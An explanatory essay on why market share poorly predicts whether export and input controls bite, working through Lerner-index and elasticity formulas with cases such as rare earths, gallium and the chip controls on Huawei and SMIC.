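# Measuring chokepoint strength by substitutability, barriers to entry and time to replicate

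## Input controls and what it means for one to bite

An input control is a government restriction on supplying a good, tool or technology that others need to produce something. Most such controls work through export licensing. A firm needs permission to ship the item abroad, and officials refuse it for certain destinations, buyers or uses. The United States, for example, bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department extended the restriction to remote use in November 2026 because Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres in third countries, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Data centres abroad that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users.

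Input controls often disappoint the governments that impose them because the buyer can find another seller, use less of the input, redesign the product, or live off its stocks until a new factory opens. The bite of a control is the loss it causes the target, in higher cost, lost output or delay. A chokepoint is an input whose controller can impose a large and lasting loss on a target by withholding it. How large and lasting the loss must be depends on what the government wants it to achieve.

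### Higher cost, lost output and delay

A control can raise the price a target pays without stopping anything the target makes. Between 2023 and 2025 China required licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers use, and then banned their sale to the United States. *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, a study by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, reports that international retail prices for high-purity grades rose by over 200 percent. American industrial consumption did not shrink, as users found substitutes and other suppliers, and some production capability developed domestically. China has since suspended the ban until 27 January 2027, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports, though it still forbids sales to American military users.

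The outcome was different for rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. China restricted their export in April 2025, and within weeks Ford temporarily closed the factory that makes its Explorer because it had run short of magnets. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) describes this case and an earlier American one. In 2018 the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from Qualcomm's chips and other inputs, and within weeks ZTE announced that its major operations had ceased. ZTE survived because Donald Trump granted it a reprieve at Xi Jinping's request.

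Delay is harder to observe, because the target eventually obtains the technology. In *Rethinking Export Controls*, Dallas quotes a judgment that past American controls on commercial technology such as satellites were "at best a tool of delay" against China. The chip controls seem to have had mixed effects. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) cites observers who report equipment shortages, bottlenecks and low yields of usable chips at Chinese chipmakers. But Washington had meant to hold Chinese producers at 14 nanometres (smaller numbers mark more advanced generations), and in September 2023 the Chinese firm Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the chip on older machines, by trial and error and at great expense. The length of the delay depends on when SMIC would have reached 7 nanometres with free access to equipment, which nobody can observe.

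A measure that predicts one of these losses may therefore fail to predict another. The gallium ban, for example, would be a success judged by prices but a failure judged by American consumption.

### Coercion and denial

Which loss matters depends on the aim of the control. Fishman, director of the centre for geoeconomics at the Council on Foreign Relations, distinguishes coercion, or using economic pressure to change another government's policies, from measures that weaken an adversary by denying it technology, capital or markets.

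*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) states that a target of coercion complies if giving in leaves it better off than living with the threat carried out. The loss must also arrive before the target has built a way around the control. China's rare-earth controls met that test in 2025, when Washington agreed to scale back tariffs in exchange for a suspension. China widened the controls that October and paused the measures in November after a summit. The pause now runs to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes that year's measures on both sides as bargaining chips, and the American ones covered ethane, a raw material for plastics with no clear bearing on national security.

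Denial can succeed without changing the target's mind. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), Sullivan said that the United States had to revisit its old premise of keeping only a "relative" advantage in key technologies and instead seek "as large of a lead as possible". The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) likewise argues for treating the chip controls as tools of long-term shaping and deterrence rather than as a quick way to force a policy change. Takshashila Institution's *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare* (2026) finds that capability denial is also among the goals of China's economic tools.

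A control that only delays a rival can achieve denial but fail at coercion. Suppose it sets the rival back two years in a technology that has a new generation every two years. The rival stays a generation behind for as long as the gap holds, which is what a government seeking denial wants. But a government that imposed the control to get a tariff lifted gains nothing if the rival would rather wait out the delay.

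The two aims can call for opposite policies. In Fishman's example, if the United States wants to deter an invasion of Taiwan by threatening a cut-off, it should let China grow more dependent on American technology and keep the cut-off in reserve. If it wants to make an invasion harder, it should cut China off now.

Coercion also makes a measure of chokepoint strength harder to test. Clayton and colleagues point out that the strongest threats may never be carried out, because the target gives way first. A record of the controls governments imposed will therefore tend to leave out the threats that worked best. The term "denial" can mislead too. *Legacies Worth Considering* explains that in military theory, "coercion by denial" means persuading an adversary by removing the benefits of its defiance. For input controls, denial means keeping the capability away, whether or not the adversary changes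 its mind.

### How market share became the yardstick

The habit of measuring this kind of power by shares goes back at least to 1945, when the economist Albert Hirschman published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, a study of how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. Hirschman wanted one number for how far a country's trade depended on a few partners. The method is to square each partner's percentage share, add the squares, and take the square root. Conversable Economist's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020) gives a worked example for an industry, which serves equally well for a country's suppliers. One supplier provides 50 percent of an input, three provide 10 percent each, and twenty provide 1 percent each:

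50² + (3 × 10²) + (20 × 1²) = 2,820

√2,820 ≈ 53

The maximum is 100, for a single supplier. Squaring the shares gives extra weight to large suppliers. If four suppliers held 20 percent each and the same twenty small ones held the rest, the top four would still hold 80 percent, but the index would fall to about 40. Orris Herfindahl reinvented the measure, without the square root, for the American steel industry in 1950. His version became the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which economics students now learn as a measure of concentration among firms.

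The calculation doesn't measure what a buyer would do if the largest seller stopped selling. The economists Adajar, Berndt and Conti, quoted by Conversable Economist, show that the squaring has a sound basis in probability, because the sum of squares is the chance that two randomly chosen units come from the same seller (28 percent in the example). They add that the index's links to market power "remain ambiguous".

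Hirschman measured shares of one country's trade, but present-day lists of chokepoints usually rank inputs by share of the world market, which is a less precise guide to any particular target's exposure. The key figure in these lists is the controlled share, the fraction of supply held by the state or coalition imposing the control. Existing or potential producers that take no part in the control are outside suppliers.

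The chip industry has attracted many of these lists. The Supply Chain Explorer, an online tool from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, highlights the inputs that only a few countries supply. Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, uses it to pick out lesser-known candidates, with data from about 2021. A selection, in order of national share:

| Input | Largest national share | Remarks in Lin |
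|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | United States, 96% | Easier to transfer and use than physical equipment |
| Tools that coat wafers with light-sensitive material | Japan, 96% | Germany, China and South Korea make less advanced versions |
| Rapid thermal processing tools | United States, 90% | Critical to several steps of fabrication |
| Wafer handlers | Japan, 88% | Relatively simple; five other countries make them |
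| Wafer bonding and aligning tools | Austria, 83% | Often seen as less important strategically |

Rapid thermal processing tools and wafer handlers are two points apart in this ranking. Lin considers rapid thermal processing tools a significant chokepoint, while several countries could probably scale up production of wafer handlers if they had to. Only the right-hand column shows this difference.

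Dallas, a professor at Union College who studies how industries are organised, finds the same habit in American policy. The official principle is "foreign availability", meaning whether a buyer can get the technology from a source outside the United States. Dallas observes that people who discuss export controls often reduce this to the American share of the world market for some essential product. Washington is more inclined to act alone when that share is high and to seek allies when it is low.

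Dallas compares two Chinese firms to show how this can go wrong. American companies or American-origin technology held over 90 percent of the market for the design software Huawei relied on. The American share of the market for deposition machines, which SMIC needed to lay thin films on wafers, was around 90 percent in several categories and 60 to 75 percent in others. Controls reached both firms in 2019 and tightened in 2020. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, from 891 billion to 636 billion yuan. SMIC's quarterly revenue more than doubled between late 2019 and late 2022, from 5.8 billion to 13 billion yuan. Vendors can withdraw a software licence at once, but SMIC kept the machines already on its factory floor. It also gained state support and business from Chinese firms that had lost their foreign suppliers.

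Comparing two firms in different businesses cannot establish why their outcomes differed, and part of Huawei's fall presumably reflects its hurried sale of a phone brand in 2020. Revenue is also a poor measure of what the controls denied each firm, since SMIC lost access to the high-end machines it needed to advance efficiently. Still, a forecast based on market share alone would have predicted similar outcomes for the two firms.

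### Definitions that go beyond share

Fishman defines a true chokepoint by three conditions. First, a single country or a coalition of close allies holds a dominant and concentrated share of the market, typically close to 90 percent. Second, substitutes are unavailable in the short term. Third, that country or coalition can inflict substantial pain on the target while suffering little itself.

Medical masks show why the condition on substitutes is needed. In January 2020 the United States imported roughly three-quarters of its masks from China. When China curbed exports, American shelves emptied, but masks were plentiful by the summer, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their N95 output. By contrast, China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, and a typical rare earth mining project takes nine years to reach production. The contrast is persuasive but not a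 clean test, because China's share was also lower for masks.

To assess asymmetric pain, Fishman compares the $3.4 billion China earned from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024 with an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers. They calculate that losing 30 percent of the American supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cut US output by 2.2 percent, or more than $600 billion. Such estimates depend on assumptions about how well factories could manage with less neodymium. The condition mainly concerns whether the controller can tolerate the harm to itself, since a control that would bite hard may still go unused if it would hurt both sides.

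Other definitions set slightly different conditions. Clayton and colleagues require a dominant share in the target's own economy, which is closer to Hirschman's original measure, and difficulty in finding alternatives. Wilse-Samson, in *Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure*, requires concentrated production, technical difficulty of substitution, importance to downstream industries, and a long wait for alternative capacity. Mertens, in *Geoeconomic Power and Vulnerability*, notes that one firm may sell both a strong chokepoint product and others that customers can easily replace, so the conditions must apply to products rather than to firms or countries. All of them require concentration or some other source of market power, but none treats a large share as sufficient.

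### Elasticity and the claim under examination

Economists use the elasticity of demand to measure how well buyers could manage with less. It is the percentage by which the quantity buyers want falls when the price rises by one percent.

Suppose an industry buys 100 tonnes of a metal a year at $10,000 a tonne, and a control removes 10 tonnes that nobody else replaces. If the elasticity of demand is 0.2, the price has to rise by about 50 percent before buyers reduce their demand to 90 tonnes. Their annual bill rises from $1 million to $1.35 million, even though they get less metal. If the elasticity is 2, the same cut raises the price by about 5 percent, and the bill falls to $945,000.

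The elasticity of outside supply is the percentage by which other sellers' output rises when the price rises by one percent. The elasticity of substitution describes how readily a buyer replaces one supplier's version of an input with another's as their relative prices change.

The claim under examination is that the share of supply a state controls, taken alone, poorly predicts whether an input control bites. Share still matters under this claim, since a state with a tenth of the supply has little to withhold, and Dallas allows that high shares may be a necessary precondition. The other four quantities are the availability of substitutes, the elasticity of demand, the cost of entry and the time to replicate. The cost of entry is what a newcomer must spend to overcome obstacles that established producers do not face. The time to replicate runs from the loss of access until outside suppliers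 deliver an adequate equivalent in the quantity needed. Economic theory links share to power over price through a formula that contains some of these quantities, and several researchers have tried to combine them into composite scores. The quantities are related. A plant that costs more will often take longer to build, and buyers who can do nothing about a shortage in its first month may have redesigned their products by its third year.

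## Why a large market share can give little power

The formula linking market share to power over price comes from antitrust, the law against monopolies and cartels. Courts can seldom observe how far a firm has raised its price above the competitive level, so they usually infer its power from its market share. *Market Power in Antitrust Cases* (1981), by the economist William Landes and the legal scholar Richard Posner, examines when this inference is sound. Landes and Posner used an older model of one large seller among many small ones, which Kaplow's *Why (Ever) Define Markets?* traces to Karl Forchheimer in 1908. George Stigler derived a version of the formula in 1940 and was the first to use it to show that share alone can mislead.

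Landes and Posner analysed a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. A government that imposes an input control stops sales altogether, so its effect has to be calculated differently, but the calculation depends on the same elasticities.

### From share to power over price

The Lerner index, L, measures a firm's power as the part of its price that exceeds marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. If P is the price and C the marginal cost, then

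L = (P − C) / P

Under perfect competition a firm sells at marginal cost, so L is zero. L is about 0.33 when the price is 50 percent above marginal cost, and 0.5 when the price is twice marginal cost.

How far a firm raises its price depends on how many sales it would lose. Let e be the elasticity of demand facing that one firm, meaning the percentage of its own sales that it loses when it raises its price by one percent. The price rise earns the firm an extra one percent of P on everything it still sells. But it loses e percent of its sales, and each lost sale costs it the margin P − C. At the most profitable price the gain and the loss are equal:

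1% × P = e% × (P − C)

(P − C) / P = 1/e

A profit-maximizing firm's Lerner index L, its markup over marginal cost as a share of price, equals 1/e, where e is the elasticity of demand the firm faces. A firm that would lose 2 percent of its sales for each 1 percent increase in price charges double its marginal cost. If it would lose 20 percent, it can charge only about 5 percent more than marginal cost.

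The next step is to work out e from the market as a whole. A dominant seller that raises its price loses sales for two reasons: buyers want less, and outside suppliers produce more. Suppose buyers purchase 100 units, of which the dominant seller provides 50. The elasticity of demand, Ed, is 2, and the elasticity of outside supply, Es, is 1. When the price rises by one percent, buyers want 2 units fewer and outside suppliers make half a unit more. The dominant seller loses 2.5 units, or 5 percent of its sales, so e is 5. For any share S, the same reasoning gives

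e = Ed/S + Es(1 − S)/S

and, since L = 1/e,

L = S / (Ed + Es(1 − S))

A larger share raises L because the sales a firm loses by raising its price are a smaller fraction of its output, and because outside suppliers have less output to expand from. But high elasticities can cancel both effects. In Landes and Posner's example, which assumes that outside suppliers cannot expand, a firm with 80 percent of a market where the elasticity of demand is 10 has an L of 0.08, the same as a firm with 8 percent of a market where the elasticity is 1. Each firm can charge about 9 percent more than its cost, but a court that looked only at shares would probably call the first a monopolist and dismiss the case against the second.

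A firm with a moderate market share can also have great power. With 40 percent of the market and both elasticities at 0.5, L is 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 0.5, and the firm can charge double its cost.

### Outside suppliers that could produce more

Market shares based on current sales leave out what other producers could make but don't. Landes and Posner therefore suggest counting rivals' idle capacity as part of the market. In their example, this correction lowers a share from 80 percent to 50 percent. That would happen, for instance, if a firm sold 80 units while its rivals sold 20 but had the capacity to make 80.

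The correction matters even more for a government that withholds supply. With those figures, if buyers lost a seller with 80 percent of the market, outside suppliers running at full capacity could replace 60 of the 80 lost units. Buyers would then be 20 percent short.

The economist Paul Samuelson described an extreme case in which a firm makes 99.9 percent of all sales but has no power over price, because other producers would supply whatever buyers wanted if it charged any more. In the formula, L falls towards zero as Es grows, for any share below 100 percent.

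Samuelson's case also shows a practical difficulty with Es, which measures outside suppliers' response as a percentage of what they already make. If a one percent price rise took them from 0.1 percent of the market to 20 percent, their elasticity would be 19,900. Even then, the dominant firm could charge about 5 percent above cost if the elasticity of demand were 1. Nobody would find a supply elasticity of 19,900 by studying how a few tiny producers had responded to past price changes. When outside supply is very small, it is more useful to ask how many units other firms could add, including firms that now make none, which is a separate question from how soon they could add them.

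### From raising a price to withholding supply

A firm with market power limits how far it cuts supply because every lost sale costs it money, but a government that imposes an input control has already decided to give up those sales. The government cares about how much the input's price changes when its supply disappears.

Some antitrust scholars want courts to focus on changes too. Carlton (2007), in *Market Definition*, a discussion paper for the US Justice Department, argues that most cases should depend on how much the disputed conduct increased a firm's power, regardless of how much it had before. *Market Power and Antitrust Enforcement* (2019) proposes inferring power from the conduct's likely effect on prices. The strength of an input control is likewise its effect compared with what would have happened without it.

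The Lerner formula cannot be applied directly to chokepoints, because it assumes that the seller already charges its most profitable price. Governments look for chokepoints with low elasticities, such as an Ed of 0.2 and an Es of 0.1. With a 50 percent share, these values give an L of 2, which is impossible because the margin cannot exceed the price. The result means that the seller could profit by raising its price further, and would keep doing so until buyers or rivals became more responsive.

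A simple model of withholding avoids this problem. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and it assumes that both elasticities stay constant however far the price moves. Let Q be the quantity buyers purchased before the control, P0 the old price and P1 the new one. At the new price, buyers want

Q × (P1/P0)^(−Ed)

Outside suppliers used to sell (1 − S) × Q. At the new price, they offer

(1 − S) × Q × (P1/P0)^Es

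The price settles where these two quantities are equal. Dividing both by Q and collecting the price terms gives

(P1/P0)^(Ed + Es) = 1 / (1 − S)

P1/P0 = (1 − S)^(−1/(Ed + Es))

The table shows how many times the old price buyers would pay.

| Controlled share | Elasticities sum to 0.3 | Elasticities sum to 1 | Elasticities sum to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 10 | 2 | 1.4 |
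| 90% | over 2,000 | 10 | 3.2 |

Withholding 90 percent of the supply of one input multiplies its price by about 3.2 if the elasticities sum to 2. Withholding only 50 percent of another input multiplies its price by about 10 if they sum to 0.3. A government that chose between the two inputs by market share would pick the one whose price it could raise less.

Share still has a large effect within each column, especially near the top of the scale, because the formula depends on the fraction of supply that remains. Going from 90 to 99 percent cuts the remaining supply to a tenth, which raises the price multiple from 3.2 to 10 if the elasticities sum to 2. Small differences in share matter less. Lin's list includes rapid thermal processing tools, with a share of 90 percent, and wafer handlers, with 88 percent. If the elasticities summed to 2 for both, withholding them would multiply prices by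 3.2 and 2.9, so the difference Lin sees between them as chokepoints must come from the elasticities.

Market share also matters more to a firm's power to withhold supply than to its power to raise prices. Landes and Posner's firms with market shares of 80 percent and 8 percent had equal power to charge above cost. If each stopped selling, the price would rise by about 17 percent in the large firm's market and 9 percent in the small firm's. The large firm could not charge much more than its cost, because buyers would leave, but it could still remove four-fifths of the supply.

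Price is only one part of the bite, and the same price rise can leave buyers with very different quantities. In this model, buyers keep a fraction of their former purchases equal to

(1 − S)^(Ed / (Ed + Es))

If 90 percent of supply disappears and the elasticities of demand (Ed) and outside supply (Es) sum to 2, the price rises to 3.2 times its old level. When Ed is 0.2 and Es is 1.8, outside suppliers replace most of the lost supply, and buyers end up with 79 percent of the original quantity. When the two values are reversed, buyers end up with 13 percent. Whether buyers are worse off in the second case depends on why they cut back. They may have switched to a good substitute, or they may have stopped making a product that was no longer profitable.

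### What the model assumes

The least realistic assumption is that elasticities stay constant. No industry would pay 2,000 times the usual price for an input, because users would redesign their products or close long before the price rose that far. Kaplow notes that economists sometimes suppose that demand becomes more elastic as prices rise, and outside supply perhaps less so, although neither has to happen. The very large figures in the table mean only that the price would rise until buyers or suppliers changed their behavior.

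Even for small supply cuts, the predicted price rise depends on the assumed shape of the demand curve. When the metal in the earlier example lost a tenth of its supply, simple division gave a price rise of about 50 percent at an elasticity of 0.2, while the constant-elasticity formula gives 69 percent. At an elasticity of 2, both methods give about 5 percent. Price forecasts are therefore least certain for the inputs that buyers find hardest to do without.

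Elasticities measured at today's price may also miss substitutes that become attractive only at a much higher one. Kaplow quotes the economist Franklin Fisher on a case in which the court had to decide whether other wrapping papers belonged to the same market as cellophane. Fisher answered that they did, but only at high cellophane prices.

The model also assumes that there is one world market, that the control cuts off all buyers, and that nobody holds stocks. Most input controls have a particular target, so supply can be rearranged. For example, if the controller makes 70 percent of world supply and the target buys 20 percent, outside suppliers could use their 30 percent to serve the target in full while the controller took over their former customers. World supply would not change, and the price might barely change. If the target bought 60 percent of world supply, outside suppliers could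 cover only half its needs, even if they sold to nobody else. The controller would also have unsold goods, because the remaining customers could not absorb everything it made.

The 70 percent share is the same in both cases, but one target loses almost nothing while the other loses half its supply because its own demand is larger. Rearranging supply also depends on whether suppliers' versions are interchangeable. If a buyer's factory works with only one supplier's machine, other suppliers are of little help.

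Stocks delay the price rise, and may reduce it if outside suppliers expand before the stocks run out. The formula also fails when the controlled share is 100 percent. It gives an infinite price because it accounts for existing outside suppliers expanding but not for new ones entering the market.

### Kaplow's criticism

Landes and Posner proposed to correct a misleading market share by redefining the market. If buyers could easily use another product instead, the analyst would add that product to the market, and the firm's share would fall. Kaplow (1982), in *The Accuracy of Traditional Market Power Analysis and a Direct Adjustment Alternative*, called this a crude tool and preferred to adjust the estimate of the firm's power directly, up or down, for each factor not reflected in the share.

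Kaplow's later work shows how redefining a market can go wrong. The formula for L holds only when every unit in the market is interchangeable. Suppose a firm sells 80 of the 100 units of a metal, the elasticity of demand is 4, and outside suppliers cannot expand. L is 0.8/4, or 0.2. Many buyers could use a second metal, which sells 300 units, so an analyst puts the two metals in one market. The firm's share falls to 20 percent. If the analyst still uses an elasticity of 4, L appears to fall to 0.05.

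But nothing about the firm has changed. The elasticity was as high as 4 partly because buyers could switch to the second metal, so the analyst has counted the substitute twice. To get the right answer, the analyst must lower the elasticity in proportion to the share, from 4 to 1, which reverses the effect of widening the market.

Kaplow concludes that market definition is useless for measuring a firm's power. Choosing the best market requires knowing which one gives the smallest error, and that requires an estimate of the firm's power. An analyst who already has that estimate should use it directly instead of defining a market. Kaplow (2013), in *Market Definition*, calls the exercise "impossible and counterproductive". Werden, of the Justice Department's antitrust division, replied in *The Relevant Market* that defining a market is both possible and useful.

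This dispute does not change the formula for L. Kaplow accepts it for interchangeable goods, and Landes and Posner agreed that the elasticities matter. For input controls, the criticism mainly affects how analysts should treat substitutes. They should define the input narrowly, as a particular grade of metal or type of machine, record the controlled share of that input, and account for substitutes in the elasticity of demand. Otherwise, one list could show a country with 90 percent of an input and another could show it with 30 percent of a broader category, and readers could mistake the difference in definitions for a disagreement about the country's power.

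### The case for using share

A great advantage of market share is that analysts can usually calculate it from trade records and industry surveys. An elasticity is harder to estimate, because prices and quantities change for many reasons at once, and past prices may never have moved as far as a supply cut-off would move them. Landes and Posner acknowledged that usable estimates might be available in few court cases. Posner later wrote that courts need to define markets only because nobody trusts that elasticities can be measured reliably in litigation.

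Direct measures of power also have problems. The Lerner index requires marginal cost, and a factory's costs may be hard to divide among the many things it makes. *Market Power Without Market Definition* (Crane, 2014) finds that neither the index nor a search for unusually high profits offers courts a robust replacement for market share. Carlton adds that prices are more than 5 percent above marginal cost in many industries that most people would call competitive, so a positive index does not by itself indicate a problem.

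Carlton defends market share only as a very crude tool that is easy to understand and may prevent egregious errors. In his view, it is best used as a first screen, to clear firms whose shares are so low that a case against them would be frivolous. Kaplow objects that even a quick screen requires choosing a market, and that anyone who can choose well already knows roughly how much power the firm has.

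For input controls, Carlton's proposal seems sound if the analyst defines the input narrowly. In the withholding model, a government with 10 percent of supply can double the price only if the two elasticities sum to about 0.15 or less. Supply and demand are likely to stay that unresponsive for long in only a few inputs, so a small share is a good reason to consider other inputs instead. A large share is much weaker evidence that a control will be effective. With 90 percent of supply, the price multiple in the table ranges from 3.2 to over 2,000, depending entirely on the elasticities, so share is more useful for eliminating inputs than for ranking those that remain.

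Landes and Posner also thought that market share is a better guide over shorter periods. In the first weeks after a cut-off, outside suppliers can do little beyond using their spare capacity, so Es is close to zero, which nearly removes one of the unknowns. The elasticity of demand is still unknown, and it too is usually low at first. Suppose half the supply vanishes and outside output is fixed. The price rises to about 6 times its original level if the elasticity of demand is 0.4, and to 32 times if it is 0.2. So even in the short run, a government that knows only its share could be wrong about the price by a factor of five.

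## How hard it is to switch to another supplier

The withholding model treats all suppliers' units of an input as interchangeable. That is close to true of gallium of a given purity, but not of chipmaking machines or banking services. A buyer who loses one supplier of these may find that similar products from other suppliers fit its needs less well. The buyer's costs then rise even if no supplier raises its prices.

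### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the percentage by which purchases from one supplier fall, relative to purchases from another, when the first supplier's relative price rises by 1 percent. Suppose a factory buys a component from both Japan and Germany, and only the Japanese price rises by 1 percent. The ratio of Japanese to German purchases falls by about 6 percent if σ is 6, and by about 1.8 percent if σ is 1.78. Perfectly interchangeable goods have an infinite σ, and inputs that a factory must use in fixed proportions have a σ of zero.

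Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, use σ to measure how much a target would lose if another country cut it off. In their model, the target's firms combine versions of an input from several foreign countries into a basket. Let p be the price of each version and a its weight, which reflects how useful the firms find it. The cost of one unit of the basket, or its price index, is

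P = (a₁p₁^(1−σ) + a₂p₂^(1−σ) + …)^(1/(1−σ))

Each term's fraction of the sum equals that supplier's share of the target's spending on the basket. If suppliers with a combined share ω (omega) stop selling, their terms drop out, and the sum shrinks to 1 − ω of its former size. The other suppliers' prices stay the same, so

new P / old P = (1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

The formula looks like the one for withholding supply, with σ − 1 in place of the two elasticities. But ω is a share of this target's imports, not of the world market. The index rises because firms must use versions they like less.

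Clayton and colleagues set σ at 6 for goods and non-financial services and at 1.78 for financial services. The table shows what the basket would cost as a multiple of its old cost.

| Share of the foreign basket lost | σ = 6 | σ = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.02 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 11 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 19 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 47 |

Here too, a ranking by share can be wrong, because losing half of a basket that is hard to replace raises its cost more than losing 90 percent of one that is easy to replace.

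In their article for policymakers, Clayton and colleagues argue that the difference between controlling 85 and 95 percent of an input is disproportionately large. The formula supports this, but the size of the effect depends on σ. Going from 85 to 95 percent cuts the remaining supply to a third, which multiplies the cost of the basket by about 4 when σ is 1.78 but only by 1.25 when σ is 6. Going from 50 to 60 percent multiplies it by 1.33 and 1.05 respectively. The last few points of share therefore matter more in both cases, but if the input is easy to replace, the target pays less than double even when the share is 95 percent.

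### Domestic alternatives and the input's weight in spending

A target can also switch to its own producers, and it may not spend much on the input in the first place. The full measure of power takes both into account. In slightly simplified notation, it is the sum over two groups of inputs, finance and everything else, of

β/(1 − β) × W × 1/(1 − h) × log(1 − F + F(1 − ω)^((h − 1)/(σ − 1)))

W is the group's weight in the target's total spending on inputs, and F is the share of the group's spending that goes abroad. h is the elasticity of substitution between home and foreign versions. Clayton and colleagues set h at half of σ, reasoning that a home version replaces the foreign basket less well than one foreign version replaces another. The last parameter, β, is 0.8, which means that firms spend 80 percent of their revenue on inputs and keep 20 percent as profit. A 1 percent rise in input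 costs therefore lowers profit by about 4 percent.

Clayton and colleagues report average shares across countries for 2019, including those of an American coalition of the United States, the euro area, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Taiwan and several other allies. Putting these averages into the formula gives the following results for a typical target.

| Step | Finance | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
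| Share of the foreign basket that the coalition controls (ω) | 78% | 54% |
| Cost of the foreign basket after the cut-off | 7 times | 1.17 times |
| Part of spending that goes abroad (F) | 17% | 21% |
| Rise in the group's cost, after firms switch to home versions | 43% | 2.9% |
| Weight in total input spending (W) | 5% | 95% |
| Rise in total input cost | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Loss of profit, in log points (close to percentages) | 7 | 11 |

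Finance accounts for 5 percent of the typical target's input spending but about 40 percent of the coalition's power over that target. Domestic alternatives do most to limit the damage. The foreign finance basket costs seven times as much, but finance as a whole costs only 43 percent more because most of it is domestic.

### American finance and Chinese goods

For their country estimates, Clayton and colleagues combined international data on trade in goods and services with OECD tables of domestic production. The United States alone controls on average 22 percent of the finance that other countries get from abroad and 9 percent of everything else they get from abroad. For China, the shares are 5 and 12 percent. Almost all of China's power therefore comes from goods, while finance is an important source of American power. Finance matters even more when American allies join in, because the coalition's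 share of foreign finance exceeds 80 or 90 percent in many countries.

The estimates vary greatly with the target. If the United States alone cut off all its exports of goods and services, Mexican firms would lose 13.8 log points of profit and Canadian firms 11.7. The loss would be 2.4 in South Korea, 1.3 in India and 0.6 in China. Mexico buys heavily from the United States, while China makes most of its own inputs. The losses are smaller as a share of national income. If profits are a fifth of national income, as in one possible version of the model, Mexico's loss is a little under 3 percent of income.

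The estimates also assume that firms have had time to rearrange all their purchases. Clayton and colleagues describe this as the medium run, so the numbers probably understate the loss in the first weeks of a control. The paper puts all goods and non-financial services into one group, and this average hides small but irreplaceable inputs. Clayton and colleagues note that China might have high shares in rare earths that their categories don't show. Their conclusion about Chinese power concerns a total cut-off of trade and doesn't identify which Chinese goods are chokepoints.

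### Whether a supplier with a tenth of the market is enough

Clayton and colleagues argue from their formula that an alternative provider with 10 percent of the market is enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the coercion a dominant power can exert. If they are right, American officials who take comfort in China's small share of world finance are relying on a misleading measure.

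The full formula supports a weaker version of this. With the average weights above, a coalition that controls 99 percent of the foreign finance basket has financial power of 26 log points. If an alternative provider grows from 1 to 10 percent, that power falls by more than half, to 11. Growth from 10 to 20 percent takes away another third. The first few percentage points are therefore the most valuable to the target, as Clayton and colleagues say. But a coalition with 90 percent still has considerable power, and whether a target can withstand it depends on what the coalition demands.

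Clayton and colleagues give the example of Russia, which developed its own system for sending financial messages between banks after it invaded Crimea in 2014 and the first sanctions followed. By their preferred data, the American coalition's share of Russia's imports of financial services fell from about 93 to 84 percent, and the coalition's financial power over Russia roughly halved. The drop in share removed about a third of the original power, and the rest of the fall came from Russia spending less on foreign finance overall. They suggest that these preparations may partly explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a muted effect.

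They also call the evidence inconclusive. One of their data sources shows the coalition's share as roughly stable, and Russia's reported financial imports drop to zero, probably because it stopped reporting them. Russia and China also have an interest in hiding such payments.

A fixed σ also fits payment systems badly, because a payment system becomes more useful as more banks join it. A new system with few members is a poor substitute, but it improves with each country that joins. Sanctions that push several countries into the same alternative could therefore raise σ for all of them and reduce the coalition's power even over countries that had not moved.

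### Controls on one buyer and on all buyers

The formula assumes that outside suppliers keep their prices constant, which is reasonable only if the target is small enough for them to serve by turning away other customers. Suppose a controller makes 90 percent of an input and supplies 90 percent of what each country buys. Outside suppliers could fully supply a country that buys 2 percent of world output, but not one that buys 20 percent. If the controller cut off everyone, all buyers would compete for the remaining 10 percent.

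In all three cases ω is 90 percent, so the price-index formula gives the same answer, which is roughly right for the small buyer and much too low in the other two cases. The argument about a provider with a tenth of the market has the same limit, because such a provider could rescue one medium-sized economy but not several large ones at once.

An export control on one small buyer hurts that buyer less than a control on all buyers would. It is also easier to evade, because the controller's other customers can resell to the target. But a controller that cuts off all buyers gives up all its export sales of the good and harms its allies along with its target.

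### Estimating σ from tariffs

All these results depend on σ, and economists disagree about its value. The figure of 6 for goods comes from earlier research on trade. Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar (2023) estimated a much lower value in *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities*.

Boehm and colleagues estimated the trade elasticity, the percentage change in imports from a country when the tariff on them changes by one percent. Governments may raise tariffs because imports have surged, and this can hide how strongly buyers respond. To get around this problem, the researchers used a World Trade Organization rule that a member must charge the same tariff to all other members, except those with which it has a special trade agreement. When the United States changes its tariff on leather shoes, it is probably not reacting to Slovakia, which sells it few. The researchers could therefore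 compare sales by minor exporters such as Slovakia with sales by countries such as Canada, whose trade agreement exempted them from the change. They did this for 183 economies and over 5,000 product categories between 1995 and 2018.

A 1 percent higher tariff reduced imports by 0.76 percent after one year, 1.02 percent after three, 1.24 percent after five and 2.06 percent after seven. The estimates then levelled off, at 2.12 percent after ten years.

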